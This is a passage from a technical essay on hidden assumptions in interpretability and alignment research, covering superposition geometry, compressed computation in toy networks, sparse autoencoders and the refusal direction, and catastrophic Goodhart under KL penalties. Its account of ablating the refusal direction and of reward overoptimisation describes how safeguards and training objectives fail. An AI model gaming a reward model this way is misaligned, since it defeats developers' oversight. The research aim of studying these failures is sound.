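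The assumption becomes hidden when someone applies the 2022 geometry to language models without mentioning that it depends on features being sparse and uncorrelated. Researchers have found that language models represent related features in clusters and the months in a circle, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that features spread as far apart as they can.

### Whether two networks agree

Correlations also affect whether separately trained networks arrange their features similarly. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small classifiers to identify which class had the most evidence in its favour. In the smallest version, six classes shared two dimensions. For each kind of data, they trained ten networks from different random seeds, then measured how well the angles between class directions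 matched across all 45 pairs.

With independent inputs, the average similarity was 0.18. It rose to 0.47 when the inputs came in correlated pairs, and to 0.92 when the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often occurred together. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the averages were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80 respectively, so the effect of the ring isn't limited to tiny networks.

Correlation between inputs affects how often adversarial attacks transfer between networks. An adversarial attack is a small change to an input that makes a network misclassify it. Attacks designed for one network worked on another in 5% of cases with independent inputs and in 98% with the ring's correlated inputs. A researcher who used only independent inputs would conclude that attacks rarely transfer, even though correlated inputs are at least as plausible for real data.

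Stevinson and colleagues propose nearly the opposite of helpful overlap, which is that features that often occur together are arranged to avoid interfering with each other. In their paired data, the two features in each pair ended up at right angles. The difference probably comes from the task. When a network reconstructs a passage, "December" is evidence for "Christmas", but when it has to pick a single class, a class that often occurs alongside the right one competes with it. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that the outcome depends on the training objective as well as the data. If a critic replaces independent features with correlated ones, the correlations alone are therefore not enough to predict the new geometry.

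When Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch on a small dataset, different random seeds led to similar arrangements of the classes. But when they started from a network already trained on millions of images, the order of the classes varied from run to run. They attribute this to the network's near-perfect accuracy. They think the similar arrangements reflect which classes a network confuses, and this network confused almost none.

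### Circles without correlated inputs

Circles can also appear when the inputs have no correlations. In modular addition, a network adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, here 113, like moving the hand of a clock with 113 hours. Prieto and colleagues included each pair of numbers only once across the training and validation data, so no pair occurred more often than another. The numbers still formed circles inside the network.

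The task explains the circle here, because the network can add positions on a clock by using the sines and cosines of their angles, and two directions that hold a sine and a cosine trace out a circle. Prieto and colleagues call these value-coding features because each direction holds a quantity, whereas the words in their other experiments are presence-coding features, which record whether something is there. The network still got 94% of additions right when the team kept only the sine and cosine directions, but accuracy fell to 3% when they removed those directions.

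A circle of months in a language model could therefore have either origin. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish incidental interference, where unrelated concepts share dimensions to save space, from structural interference, where the geometry represents how concepts relate. They suggest that interference between days of the week may be structural because a model needs to represent their order. The bag-of-words results weaken that inference, since compressing text is enough to produce such a circle even if nothing later uses it. Researchers can check whether the concepts occur together in the data, and alter the circle to see whether the model's behaviour changes. The distinction also matters for sparse autoencoders, which split activations into separate directions and can lose the relations between them.

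### What clean neurons would mean

Elhage and colleagues noted that neurons with one clear meaning seemed rare in large language models, which is part of the case for superposition. That evidence would be weaker if most neurons turned out to have one main function once positive and negative activations are counted separately.

That would weaken the argument from messy neurons, but it would matter less for the toy model above. The model's hidden layer has no activation function, so one can rotate all the directions together without changing what the network does, and no individual dimension has a special meaning as a neuron might. The same is true of word embeddings and of the main channel that carries information between a transformer's layers. Features could overlap in all these places even if every neuron elsewhere were clean.

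Such neurons could even be consistent with the 2022 paper. In its experiments on computation in superposition, many neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and small weights for one or more secondary features, so they would appear to represent mainly one feature. Counting positive and negative activations separately also allows a neuron to represent two features, much as two opposite directions share a dimension in the toy model. If two rare, independent features share a neuron, they will seldom be active at once, so the neuron would appear to represent a single feature on most inputs.

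Finding clean neurons also wouldn't show whether overlap between related concepts helps. A neuron that responded to both "December" and "Christmas" would probably count as clean because the two concepts are related, but it would also be an example of the sharing that Prieto and colleagues describe.

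## Assuming that labels contain only the intended task

Superposition as described so far concerns only how a layer stores features. Computation in superposition is the stronger idea that a layer can also compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, as long as few inputs are active at once. If language models do this, studying them one neuron at a time would miss much of what they compute.

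Shi and colleagues describe hand-designed networks that share neurons in this way, but leave open which objectives lead to such circuits through training. In early 2025, a small trained network seemed to be an example, but its apparent success depended on something unintended in the labels.

### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) uses a network with 100 inputs to test a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. Each input is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. For every input $x_i$, the network has to output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$.

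A fixed random matrix $E$ maps the inputs into a 1,000-dimensional space, where each input has its own unit vector. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads from this space and writes back to it. A residual path adds the original contents of the space to the neurons' output, and the transpose of $E$ maps the sum to the 100 outputs. Training changes only the weights into and out of the neurons. The residual path is meant to supply $x_i$, which leaves the neurons to supply $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$.

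One neuron can compute one ReLU exactly, so a naive solution is to compute 50 of the functions and ignore the other 50. Ignoring a function costs, on average over the values of an active input,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2\big]=\tfrac12\int_{-1}^{1}\mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2\,dx=\tfrac12\int_0^1 x^2\,dx=\tfrac16\approx 0.167 .$$

Half of the functions cost this much and the other half cost nothing, so the naive loss is $1/12 \approx 0.0833$ per feature. (These figures are mean squared errors divided by the probability $p$ that an input is active, which makes different levels of sparsity comparable.)

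The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs similarly. Several neurons contributed to each output, and an input of 1 produced an output of about 1.6 instead of the correct 2. The 50 neurons therefore seemed to be computing 100 functions, though imperfectly.

Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they used a new term, compressed computation, and left distinguishing the two for later work.

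### How other inputs get into the labels

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the parts of the network that aren't trained. One of them, Stefan Heimersheim, had also worked on the original paper.

With $A$ for the weights into the neurons and $B$ for the weights out of them, the network computes

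$$\hat y = E^T\big(Ex + B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(AEx)\big) = E^TE\,x + E^TB\,\mathrm{ReLU}(AEx).$$

If $E^TE$ were the identity matrix, the first term would be exactly $x$. But random directions in 1,000 dimensions are only nearly at right angles, so each input leaks slightly into the outputs for the others. To reach the target $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the neurons have to correct for this as well. They must produce

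$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + x - E^TE\,x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - E^TE .$$

The diagonal of the mixing matrix $M$ is zero because each direction has length 1. The other entries typically have magnitude $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$. The neurons' label for feature $i$ is therefore $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ plus or minus about 3% of every other active input.

This leak comes from the architecture, but it amounts to a property of the labels. Since only the neurons learn, training the full network on clean labels is the same problem as training a bare layer of 50 neurons on the labels $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$. Bhagat and colleagues trained the bare layer and reproduced the original results. They got similar results with a random $M$ and an almost exact match with a random symmetric one, although neither matrix came from an embedding.

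Reading the outputs with the pseudoinverse of $E$ instead of its transpose would also remove the leak, without changing the architecture. This would make $M$ zero, since 1,000 dimensions are enough to recover all 100 inputs exactly. The hidden assumption was that the neurons' labels contained only the 100 ReLU functions.

Braun and colleagues noticed that the residual path gives only a "noisy identity". They checked where the noise in the trained network's outputs came from and found that the neurons contributed most of it. But comparing amounts of noise in a trained network can't show what its neurons would have learned without the leak.

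### Why a leak can lower the loss

Extra terms in the labels make the task harder for the naive solution. A layer that computed 50 ReLUs perfectly and ignored the leaks would incur an extra loss of $99 \times \tfrac{1}{1000} \times \tfrac13 \approx 0.033$, bringing its total to about 0.116. The trained network reached a loss of 0.06, which still needs explaining.

Consider a miniature version with two inputs, one neuron and a leak of $m > 0$ between the inputs, and suppose that exactly one input is active at a time. If the active input has a positive value $v$, its own label is $v$ and the other label is $mv$. If $v$ is negative, the labels are 0 and $mv$. Let the neuron read the sum of the inputs and write $a$ times the result to both outputs. For positive $v$, the squared error is

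$$\big[(1-a)^2 + (m-a)^2\big]v^2 ,$$

which is smallest at $a = (1+m)/2$, where it equals $(1-m)^2v^2/2$. For negative $v$ the neuron is silent and the error is $m^2v^2$. Averaged over all values of $v$, the loss is

$$L(m)=\tfrac16\Big[\tfrac12(1-m)^2+m^2\Big].$$

Without a leak, the loss is $1/12$, the same as the naive solution's. As $m$ grows, the loss falls to $1/18 \approx 0.056$ at $m = 1/3$ and then rises again.

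The neuron does this by giving the same response to both inputs, not by computing two functions. The leak makes the two labels more alike, so a single response fits both of them better. With 100 inputs, each leak is much smaller, but every feature has 99 of them, and together they can have a similar effect.

### Taking the leak away

The most direct test is to set $M$ to zero, which makes the labels clean. When Bhagat and colleagues did this, the network's loss on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.0833. If the network had been computing 100 functions by sharing neurons, clean labels should not have hurt it.

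They also varied the size of the leak by drawing the entries of $M$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, training a new network for each value they tried between 0 and 0.08. The loss fell until $\sigma$ reached about 0.03 and then rose, much as in the two-input example.

The original embedding has 1,000 dimensions, which is close to the best value. Braun and colleagues chose that width because the trained network beat the baseline there, and they noted that narrower embeddings did worse because of interference. A much wider embedding would have had even less interference, but judging by the sweep, it would also have removed most of the trained network's advantage over the baseline.

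The original claim could still have held if the leak had only helped training find a good solution that would then work without it. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues took a network that had learned with the leak and continued training it on clean labels. The loss went straight back to the naive level.

The weights also fit the new explanation. The neurons read from and wrote to directions that lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace spanned by the eigenvectors of $M$ with positive eigenvalues. In the two-input example, the corresponding direction is the sum of the inputs, which the shared neuron reads. When the team removed the ReLU and passed directions through the weights alone, about 50 leading directions came through well and the rest came out much weaker. Fifty neurons can't carry more than 50 directions this way, but the clean task doesn't favor these particular directions.

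The last test concerned sparsity. Braun and colleagues had evaluated each network only at the sparsity it was trained on. Bhagat and colleagues evaluated each one across a range, and found two different solutions:

- Networks trained with $p$ below about 0.05 spread each feature over several neurons. They did well on sparse inputs and less well on dense ones.
- Networks trained with $p$ above about 0.2 mostly gave half of the features one neuron each and approximated the rest with a constant offset.

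The original measurements had joined these two solutions into a single curve, which is why the network's performance had seemed to depend so little on sparsity.

Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain how the trained network works. They constructed a set of weights without training, directly from $M$, using a matrix factorisation that keeps the input weights non-negative. These weights achieved a loss below 0.0833 over a range of leak sizes, but they never matched the trained network's loss and were less sparse than its weights. The team also didn't determine how well the best naive solution could do on leaky labels. These gaps justify the "probably" in their title for claims about the mechanism, but they don't affect the result on clean labels.

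The effect disappeared with clean labels. Assuming clean labels is clearly plausible, because they are the task Braun and colleagues meant to set. A defender could argue that leaks are realistic because large models probably crowd many features into their residual paths and have to correct for the interference. That would be a good reason to study how networks make such corrections, but it wouldn't make this network an example of 50 neurons computing 100 functions.

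### Sharing neurons under a different loss

Bhagat and colleagues limited their conclusion to the existing model and hoped others would find a better one. It would have been a mistake to conclude that training can't produce computation in superposition in a network like this. Lucius Bushnaq, an author of the original paper, suggested changing the loss.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, followed that suggestion. They removed the residual path, so that $M = 0$, and found that squared error still produced the naive solution. When they instead raised the errors to powers above 2, every exponent they tried (2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8) led the network to share its neurons and spread the error almost evenly over all 100 features. The standard deviation of the features' errors, divided by their mean, was 0.999 with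 squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 with the higher exponents.

The two-input example suggests why 2 is the dividing line. Without a leak, the naive solution makes an error of $v$ on one of the inputs and none on the other, so with exponent $q$ its average cost is $v^q/2$. The shared neuron makes an error of $v/2$ on both outputs, whichever input is active, which costs

$$2\left(\tfrac{v}{2}\right)^q = 2^{1-q}\,v^q .$$

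The two losses are equal at $q = 2$. At $q = 4$, the loss is $v^4/8$ for sharing and $v^4/2$ for the naive solution, because a high exponent increases the loss from one large error relative to two small ones.

In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, features remain distinguishable, unlike in that shared neuron. Each feature activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, which the researchers call its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. Any two codewords overlap only a little, so the output weights can identify a feature from which neurons are active. To check this, the researchers moved one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons. In every case, the strongest output was then the second feature.

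Once the codewords are known, three numbers describe most of the network: the weight from a feature to the neurons in its codeword, the slightly negative weight to all other neurons, and the scale of the output weights, which otherwise invert the input weights as well as possible. A network rebuilt from these numbers had 1.13 times the loss of the trained one, while the naive solution had about 28 times. Codewords designed by hand did equally well (1.12 times) if their overlaps were small. Giving every input weight its own value reduced the loss to 1.05 times that of the trained network, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't fully understand what those values encode.

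They also restored the random embedding without the residual path, and the network learned the same solution. So in the original model, the embedding caused trouble only in combination with the residual path, which passed the leaks on to the neurons as part of their task.

### What counts as doing better

The new network would not beat the naive baseline, the comparison that made the old one look impressive. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained the clean-label network with both squared and fourth-power errors. At $p = 0.01$, the mean squared error was 0.00083 for the squared-error network and 0.00119 for the fourth-power one. Dividing by $p$ gives 0.083 and 0.119, so the first network's error is at the naive baseline and the second's is well above it.

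This is consistent with the follow-up, because each network minimises the loss it was given. The network with codewords gets every active feature roughly right but makes small errors in many outputs that should be zero. Under squared error, those small errors together outweigh the improvement on the active features, while under the fourth power they add very little to the loss. The claim that "50 neurons can handle 100 functions better than the naive solution" is therefore incomplete without a stated error measure.

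It is also unclear which way of counting is closer to what a real model is trained to do. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, with a loss that is neither a squared error nor a fourth power, and many rough answers may be more useful to a later layer than a few precise ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether their solution would appear in deeper networks or with more realistic computations.

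Other tasks can produce other kinds of sharing. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of 100 yes-or-no inputs, typically with 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs. The learned solution uses every neuron for every output, rather than a codeword of six neurons. Newgas also weighted the errors so that the rare cases with active inputs counted as much in total as the very common case where both inputs are off.

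### A test bed with an uncertain answer

Researchers were already using the original network to test interpretability methods while its interpretation was in doubt. Braun and colleagues reported that their decomposition method found a separate component for each of the 100 functions, and counted this as recovering the network's true mechanisms. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) then tested an improved method on a set of toy models "with known ground-truth mechanisms", including this network.

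Both methods found 100 components in the weights into the neurons, one per input. They disagreed on the weights out of the neurons, where the older method found about 100 components and the newer one found a single large component. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the older result was wrong and blamed a badly chosen setting. They also acknowledged that they had originally been unsure of the right answer for these weights. In a footnote about how the network might perform its task, they mentioned the analysis by Bhagat and colleagues, which first appeared in 2025.

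These tests still have some value even though the original claim failed. A decomposition method should work on whatever a network has learned, and the components did closely match the contribution of each neuron in the target network. But the expected answer, one component per ReLU function, came from the intended task. If the neurons are largely fitting $M$, that may not be the right decomposition, and a method that returns it has passed a weaker test than it seemed.

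The network trained on fourth powers is a better candidate for this purpose, because researchers have worked out most of its mechanism independently of the methods they want to test. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use it that way.

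## Assuming that general text covers the concept sought

To look for features in a real language model, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder on activations recorded while the model processes text, usually a general collection of web pages and other documents. If they then search the autoencoder's features for a concept such as refusal and find nothing, they may conclude that the model has no such feature. That conclusion follows only if the text contained the concept often enough for the autoencoder to learn it.

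### Why rare concepts lose out

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation $x$ as $\hat x = W_{dec}\,z + b$, where most entries of the list $z$ are zero. Researchers call each entry a latent, and its direction is a column of $W_{dec}$. In the standard design, no latent can be negative, and training minimises the average over the text of

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of using latents.

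Suppose a concept occurs in a share $p$ of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each time, it adds a component of length $a$ to the activation, in a direction that no other latent covers. Without a latent for the concept, each occurrence costs $a^2$. With one, the best value is $z = a-\lambda/2$, as long as $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$, and the average loss falls by

$$p\left(a-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 .$$

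This saving is positive however small $p$ is, so an autoencoder with unlimited latents would benefit from learning even the rarest concept. But real autoencoders have a fixed number of latents, so learning one concept can mean leaving out another. Suppose $a-\lambda/2$ is 1 for a concept that occurs in one token in 1,000, and 3 for a concept that occurs in one token in 100,000. A latent for the first saves 0.001 and a latent for the second only 0.00009, so the first is the better use of a latent. In text where both occur in one token in 1,000, the second would be better, because it would save 0.009.

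Rare concepts also provide few examples to learn from. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* describes a 2026 case in which a search for birds with purple underparts retrieved four photographs, none of which showed a bird with that feature. Very few birds in the collection had purple underparts.

When a concept has no latent of its own, the autoencoder may still approximate it with a sum of many latents that each stand mainly for something else. The reconstruction can then look fine, even though someone inspecting the latents one by one would not find the concept.

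### The refusal direction of a small chat model

Developers make a chat model by taking a base model, which was trained only to predict text, and fine-tuning it on conversations. Researchers found in 2024 that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. Removing the direction stops refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. The researchers compute the direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. The result is a known direction in a real model that an autoencoder ought to find.

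Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) reported in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* that autoencoders trained on a base model usually reconstruct the chat model's activations well. The same team then tested the refusal direction and got a much less encouraging result.

One experiment compared two autoencoders trained on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a model with half a billion parameters. One learned from the Pile, a general text collection, and the other from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Everything else was the same, including the number of latents (32,768), the amount of text (400 million tokens) and the chat formatting around each example.

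The two autoencoders were fairly close on the usual measure, the share of variance in the activations that they explained. On chat data, the one trained on chat explained 81% and the one trained on the Pile explained 75%. On the Pile, the figures were 74% and 81%, respectively. But it took more than 32 latents from the Pile autoencoder to rebuild the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat autoencoder did.

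The latents also differed. The three that contributed most in the chat autoencoder all fired at the end of a request, two for harmful requests and one for harmless ones. In the Pile autoencoder, one of the top three often fired at the end of the assistant's answer, and another fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The team suspects that general text contains plenty of writing about harm but few harmful instructions, so the autoencoder learned a broad latent for mentions of harm.

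An autoencoder trained on the base model's activations on chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile, so the choice of training text mattered more than whether the model had been fine-tuned for chat.

A researcher who had only the Pile autoencoder could reasonably have concluded that this model has no clean refusal feature. Training the autoencoder on chat data, at least as plausible a choice for a chat model, reverses that conclusion. But the experiment used one small model and one autoencoder per dataset, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to chance. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* provides some evidence from GPT-2 small, another small model, that such gaps aren't all chance. With a new random seed, about 55% of latents in the largest autoencoders had a close match, compared with 6% to 29%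 when the training text changed.

### Does feature drift contradict this?

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, seem to report the opposite. They trained autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using only general text, and applied them to chat. Switching to chat data raised the share of unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model's activations added another 2–3%. Autoencoders trained directly on chat did about 9% better with only a quarter as much training text, so the full advantage of training on chat may be larger.

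Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active, instead of creating new ones. They call this feature drift. Part of their evidence comes from tokens on which the base and chat models' activations clearly differed. On these tokens, the autoencoders still captured much of what was specific to the chat model, but they used largely different latents than for the base model.

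They also tested refusal on Gemma 2 2B. A direction rebuilt from their 64 best latents had a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the true refusal direction (1 would mean the two point the same way). Since $0.51^2 \approx 0.26$, the latents account for about a quarter of the true direction's squared length. The best single latent reached only 0.10. Yet when the team removed the rebuilt direction from the model's activations, the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 100% to about 10%, as it did with the true direction. Adding the rebuilt direction to the activations on harmless prompts caused refusals about half the time.

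The two findings are compatible because one is about the average activation and the other is about a particular direction. Refusal matters at only a few tokens, so an autoencoder can lose most of the refusal direction and its average score will hardly change. The Pile autoencoder lost most of that direction while still explaining 75% of the variance on chat data. The studies' results on refusal itself are roughly consistent, since using 64 latents to reconstruct a quarter of the direction isn't sparse either.

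The claim that fine-tuning creates few new features is harder to support this way. An autoencoder trained on the base model has a fixed set of latents, so it can show old features becoming active but can't show a new one. The missing three quarters of the refusal direction could be new or could be something the base model already represented but general text rarely activated. The Qwen result with the base model and chat data favours the second explanation. But Galichin and colleagues note that the base models of the later Qwen2.5 family had already been trained on a lot of conversation, and if that is also true of Qwen 1.5, the result may not apply to other models.

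Not all autoencoders transfer. Kissane and colleagues found that theirs failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed more than usual during fine-tuning. Their autoencoders also failed on some unusually large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total.

### Recognising questions that have no answer

Even if an autoencoder has a suitable latent, researchers need labeled examples to find it among tens of thousands. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* using answerability, or whether a question can be answered from the information available. "When was John Lofting born?" is answerable if the passage gives the date, and $n \times t$ is answerable if the prompt gives both values.

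The experiment used existing autoencoders with about 131,000 latents for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2. It compared the latents that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions in 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, with ordinary linear probes trained on the same examples. On new SQuAD questions, the best single latents were right about 80% of the time and the probes about 90%. The probes had an advantage here because training can adjust all their weights to fit the examples.

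Neither method was reliably better on other kinds of question:

- On simple equations, several latents and the probe did well.
- On another set of questions about passages, a few latents matched the probe.
- On questions about celebrities, some latents did well and the probe did badly.
- On yes/no questions, the latents did badly.

The results above come from a late layer, and both methods generally did worse in an earlier one. When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, however, they found a latent with over 80% accuracy for every dataset. So the autoencoder contained useful latents for equations and celebrities, but a search on SQuAD selected different ones. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets. Most results got worse when they searched and trained on the yes/no questions instead.

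A failed search on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a latent is missing. The autoencoders' training data may have added to the problem. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who released the autoencoders, report that they trained them on general text formatted as user prompts, without any of the chat model's own answers.

### A neuron with three meanings

The text that researchers search can also create the appearance of a concept. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this before sparse autoencoders became popular. BERT is an early language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, each of which the team treated as a neuron. To interpret a neuron, they looked at the ten sentences that activated it most.

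On the question-and-answer site Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Any one of these collections would have suggested a clear meaning for the neuron.

Two people independently looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of sentences picked at random. Across the four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

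Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to BERT's tendency to place similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the neighbours change with the dataset. Annotators also sometimes saw patterns that weren't there. But some directions did have a consistent meaning. Certain words became steadily more or less frequent along a neuron's direction in all four datasets, and this happened far more often than chance would predict.

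*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion. The neurons it studies predict a particular next word, so they should behave more consistently, and its examples come from the Pile, whose many sources make a consistent pattern more meaningful. This argument is reasonable for common words but not for refusal, because even the Pile had too few harmful instructions.

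### How much comes from the text alone

If random directions in BERT can look meaningful, a network that has learned nothing might too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on each normal model and on copies with random weights.

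To score each latent, the team had a language model explain when the latent fires, then measured how well a language model could use the explanation to pick out the right examples. The AUROC was similar for trained and random networks, especially in the larger models. It fell to near chance in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random representation, so that the network had no information that two occurrences were the same word.

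One possible reason is that text is already sparse, since most words are absent from any given sentence. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is sparse and the columns of $D$ are the feature directions. A random layer with weights $W$ turns this into

$$Wx=(WD)\,z ,$$

which is the same sparse list with new directions. An autoencoder can find those directions even though the layer has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks with ReLUs can make their inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

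The scores didn't capture one difference between the latents in random and trained networks. In random networks, latents tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while in trained networks, latents in deeper layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing about trained models. Their result limits what a good average score can show, because a latent for the word "Tuesday" is easy to explain whether or not the network has learned anything about days. They also cite work on chess, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Useful chess concepts don't necessarily occur as sparsely as words do.

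### The shape of a concept

Suitable training text doesn't solve every problem either. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks (tricks for getting around refusals) that were absent from the training examples. Linear probes were almost perfect. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of their gap with the linear probes. Adding the probes' own training prompts to that data made no significant difference, which is hard to explain if the concept's rarity was the only problem.

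Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection* argues that recent comparisons of sparse autoencoders with probes may understate the value of autoencoders, because they mostly used clean labels and familiar data. This objection applies less to this test because it used new datasets as well as new jailbreaks.

Another possible reason is that the autoencoder's design doesn't suit the concept. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out in *Projecting Assumptions* what each common design assumes about how concepts are arranged in the activations. In the standard ReLU design, a latent fires when $w\cdot x+b>0$, which is true everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all others. JumpReLU, a variant that ignores latent activations below a threshold, has the same restriction.

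Suppose a model represents "annoyed", "angry" and "furious" at the points 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A latent that fires for "angry" must also fire for at least one of the other two, however much text about anger the autoencoder is trained on.

Galichin and colleagues used TopK, a design that keeps only the $k$ most active latents for each input. Hindupur and colleagues show that this design assumes that concepts are separated by angle and all have the same number of dimensions. They also cite evidence that real concepts may vary in dimension: truth can occupy a single direction, days of the week a two-dimensional plane, and refusal several directions related to role-play and hypothetical stories.

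They tested these predictions on artificial clusters, using the F1 score, which is 1 if a latent fires on every example of a concept and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate and at most about 0.5 on one that it couldn't. Another experiment used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the number of dimensions in the cluster, while the other designs adjusted how many latents they used.

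Hindupur and colleagues then built an alternative, SpaDE, whose latents respond to how close an activation is to learned reference points. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster and had the most specific latents on activations from an image model. But SpaDE also relies on the assumption that distance separates concepts, and it can split a concept into overly narrow special cases. The tests also used mutually exclusive concepts, such as image classes, whereas a harmful request can also be polite, written in French and about chemistry.

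## Assuming that reward errors have light tails

When developers train a language model on a reward model's scores, they also select for answers that the reward model overrates. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely if very large reward errors aren't rare enough.

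### Reward, error and the penalty

Let $V$ be the true value of an answer and $X$ the reward model's error, so that the measured reward is $U = V + X$. With $Q$ for the distribution of the original model's answers and $P$ for the trained model's, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_P[U]-\beta\,D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q),\qquad D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} .$$

The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ measures, in nats, how far the trained model has moved from the original model. It is zero if the two models behave identically. The weight $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat. Developers hope that the reward model is accurate enough on answers the original model would plausibly have given.

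An error $X$ has a heavy tail if $P(X>t)$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $e^{at}\,P(X>t)$ goes to infinity for every $a>0$. Otherwise, its tail is light. Gaussian and exponential errors have light tails, while an error with $P(X>t)=t^{-2}$ has a heavy one. At $t=20$, this probability is about two in a billion for an exponential with mean 1 and one in 400 for the power law.

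Kwa and colleagues proved one result for each kind of tail:

- Suppose $X$ and $V$ are independent, both have light tails, and $V$ has no upper limit. Then the average $V$ of the best model under the penalty grows without limit as $\beta$ falls to zero.
- Suppose $U$ has a heavy tail and a finite average. Then some models achieve an average reward as high as you like with a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. If $V$ has a light tail, its average under these models approaches the original model's.

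They call the second outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Any unqualified claim that a KL penalty keeps reward errors harmless therefore tacitly assumes that the errors have light tails.

### What 0.02 nats can buy

Suppose $P(X>t)=t^{-2}$ for $t\ge 1$. The original model then produces an error above one million with probability $q=10^{-12}$. Raise this probability to $p=0.001$ by making all those outcomes more likely by the same factor, and make everything else slightly less likely. The cost is

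$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\approx 0.0207-0.0010\approx 0.02\ \text{nats}.$$

Each of these outcomes adds more than a million to the reward, so the average rises by at least $0.001\times 10^6=1{,}000$. The actual gain is about 2,000, because the average error beyond a threshold $t$ is

$$\frac{1}{t^{-2}}\int_t^\infty x\cdot 2x^{-3}\,dx=2t .$$

Moving a probability of one in a million beyond one billion also adds about 2,000 to the mean, but the KL divergence is only 0.00003 nats. In general, moving probability $c/t$ beyond $t$ adds about $2c$ to the mean, with a KL divergence of about $(c/t)\ln(ct)$ that goes to zero as $t$ grows.

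Now suppose the error has an exponential tail with mean 1. An error above one million has probability $e^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, so raising this to 0.001 costs about 1,000 nats. The cheapest way to raise the average is to reweight every outcome $x$ by $e^{\lambda x}$, which produces another exponential distribution with a larger mean $m$. This costs

$$m-1-\ln m .$$

Setting the cost to 0.02 gives $m\approx 1.21$, so 0.02 nats buys a gain of only about 0.2.

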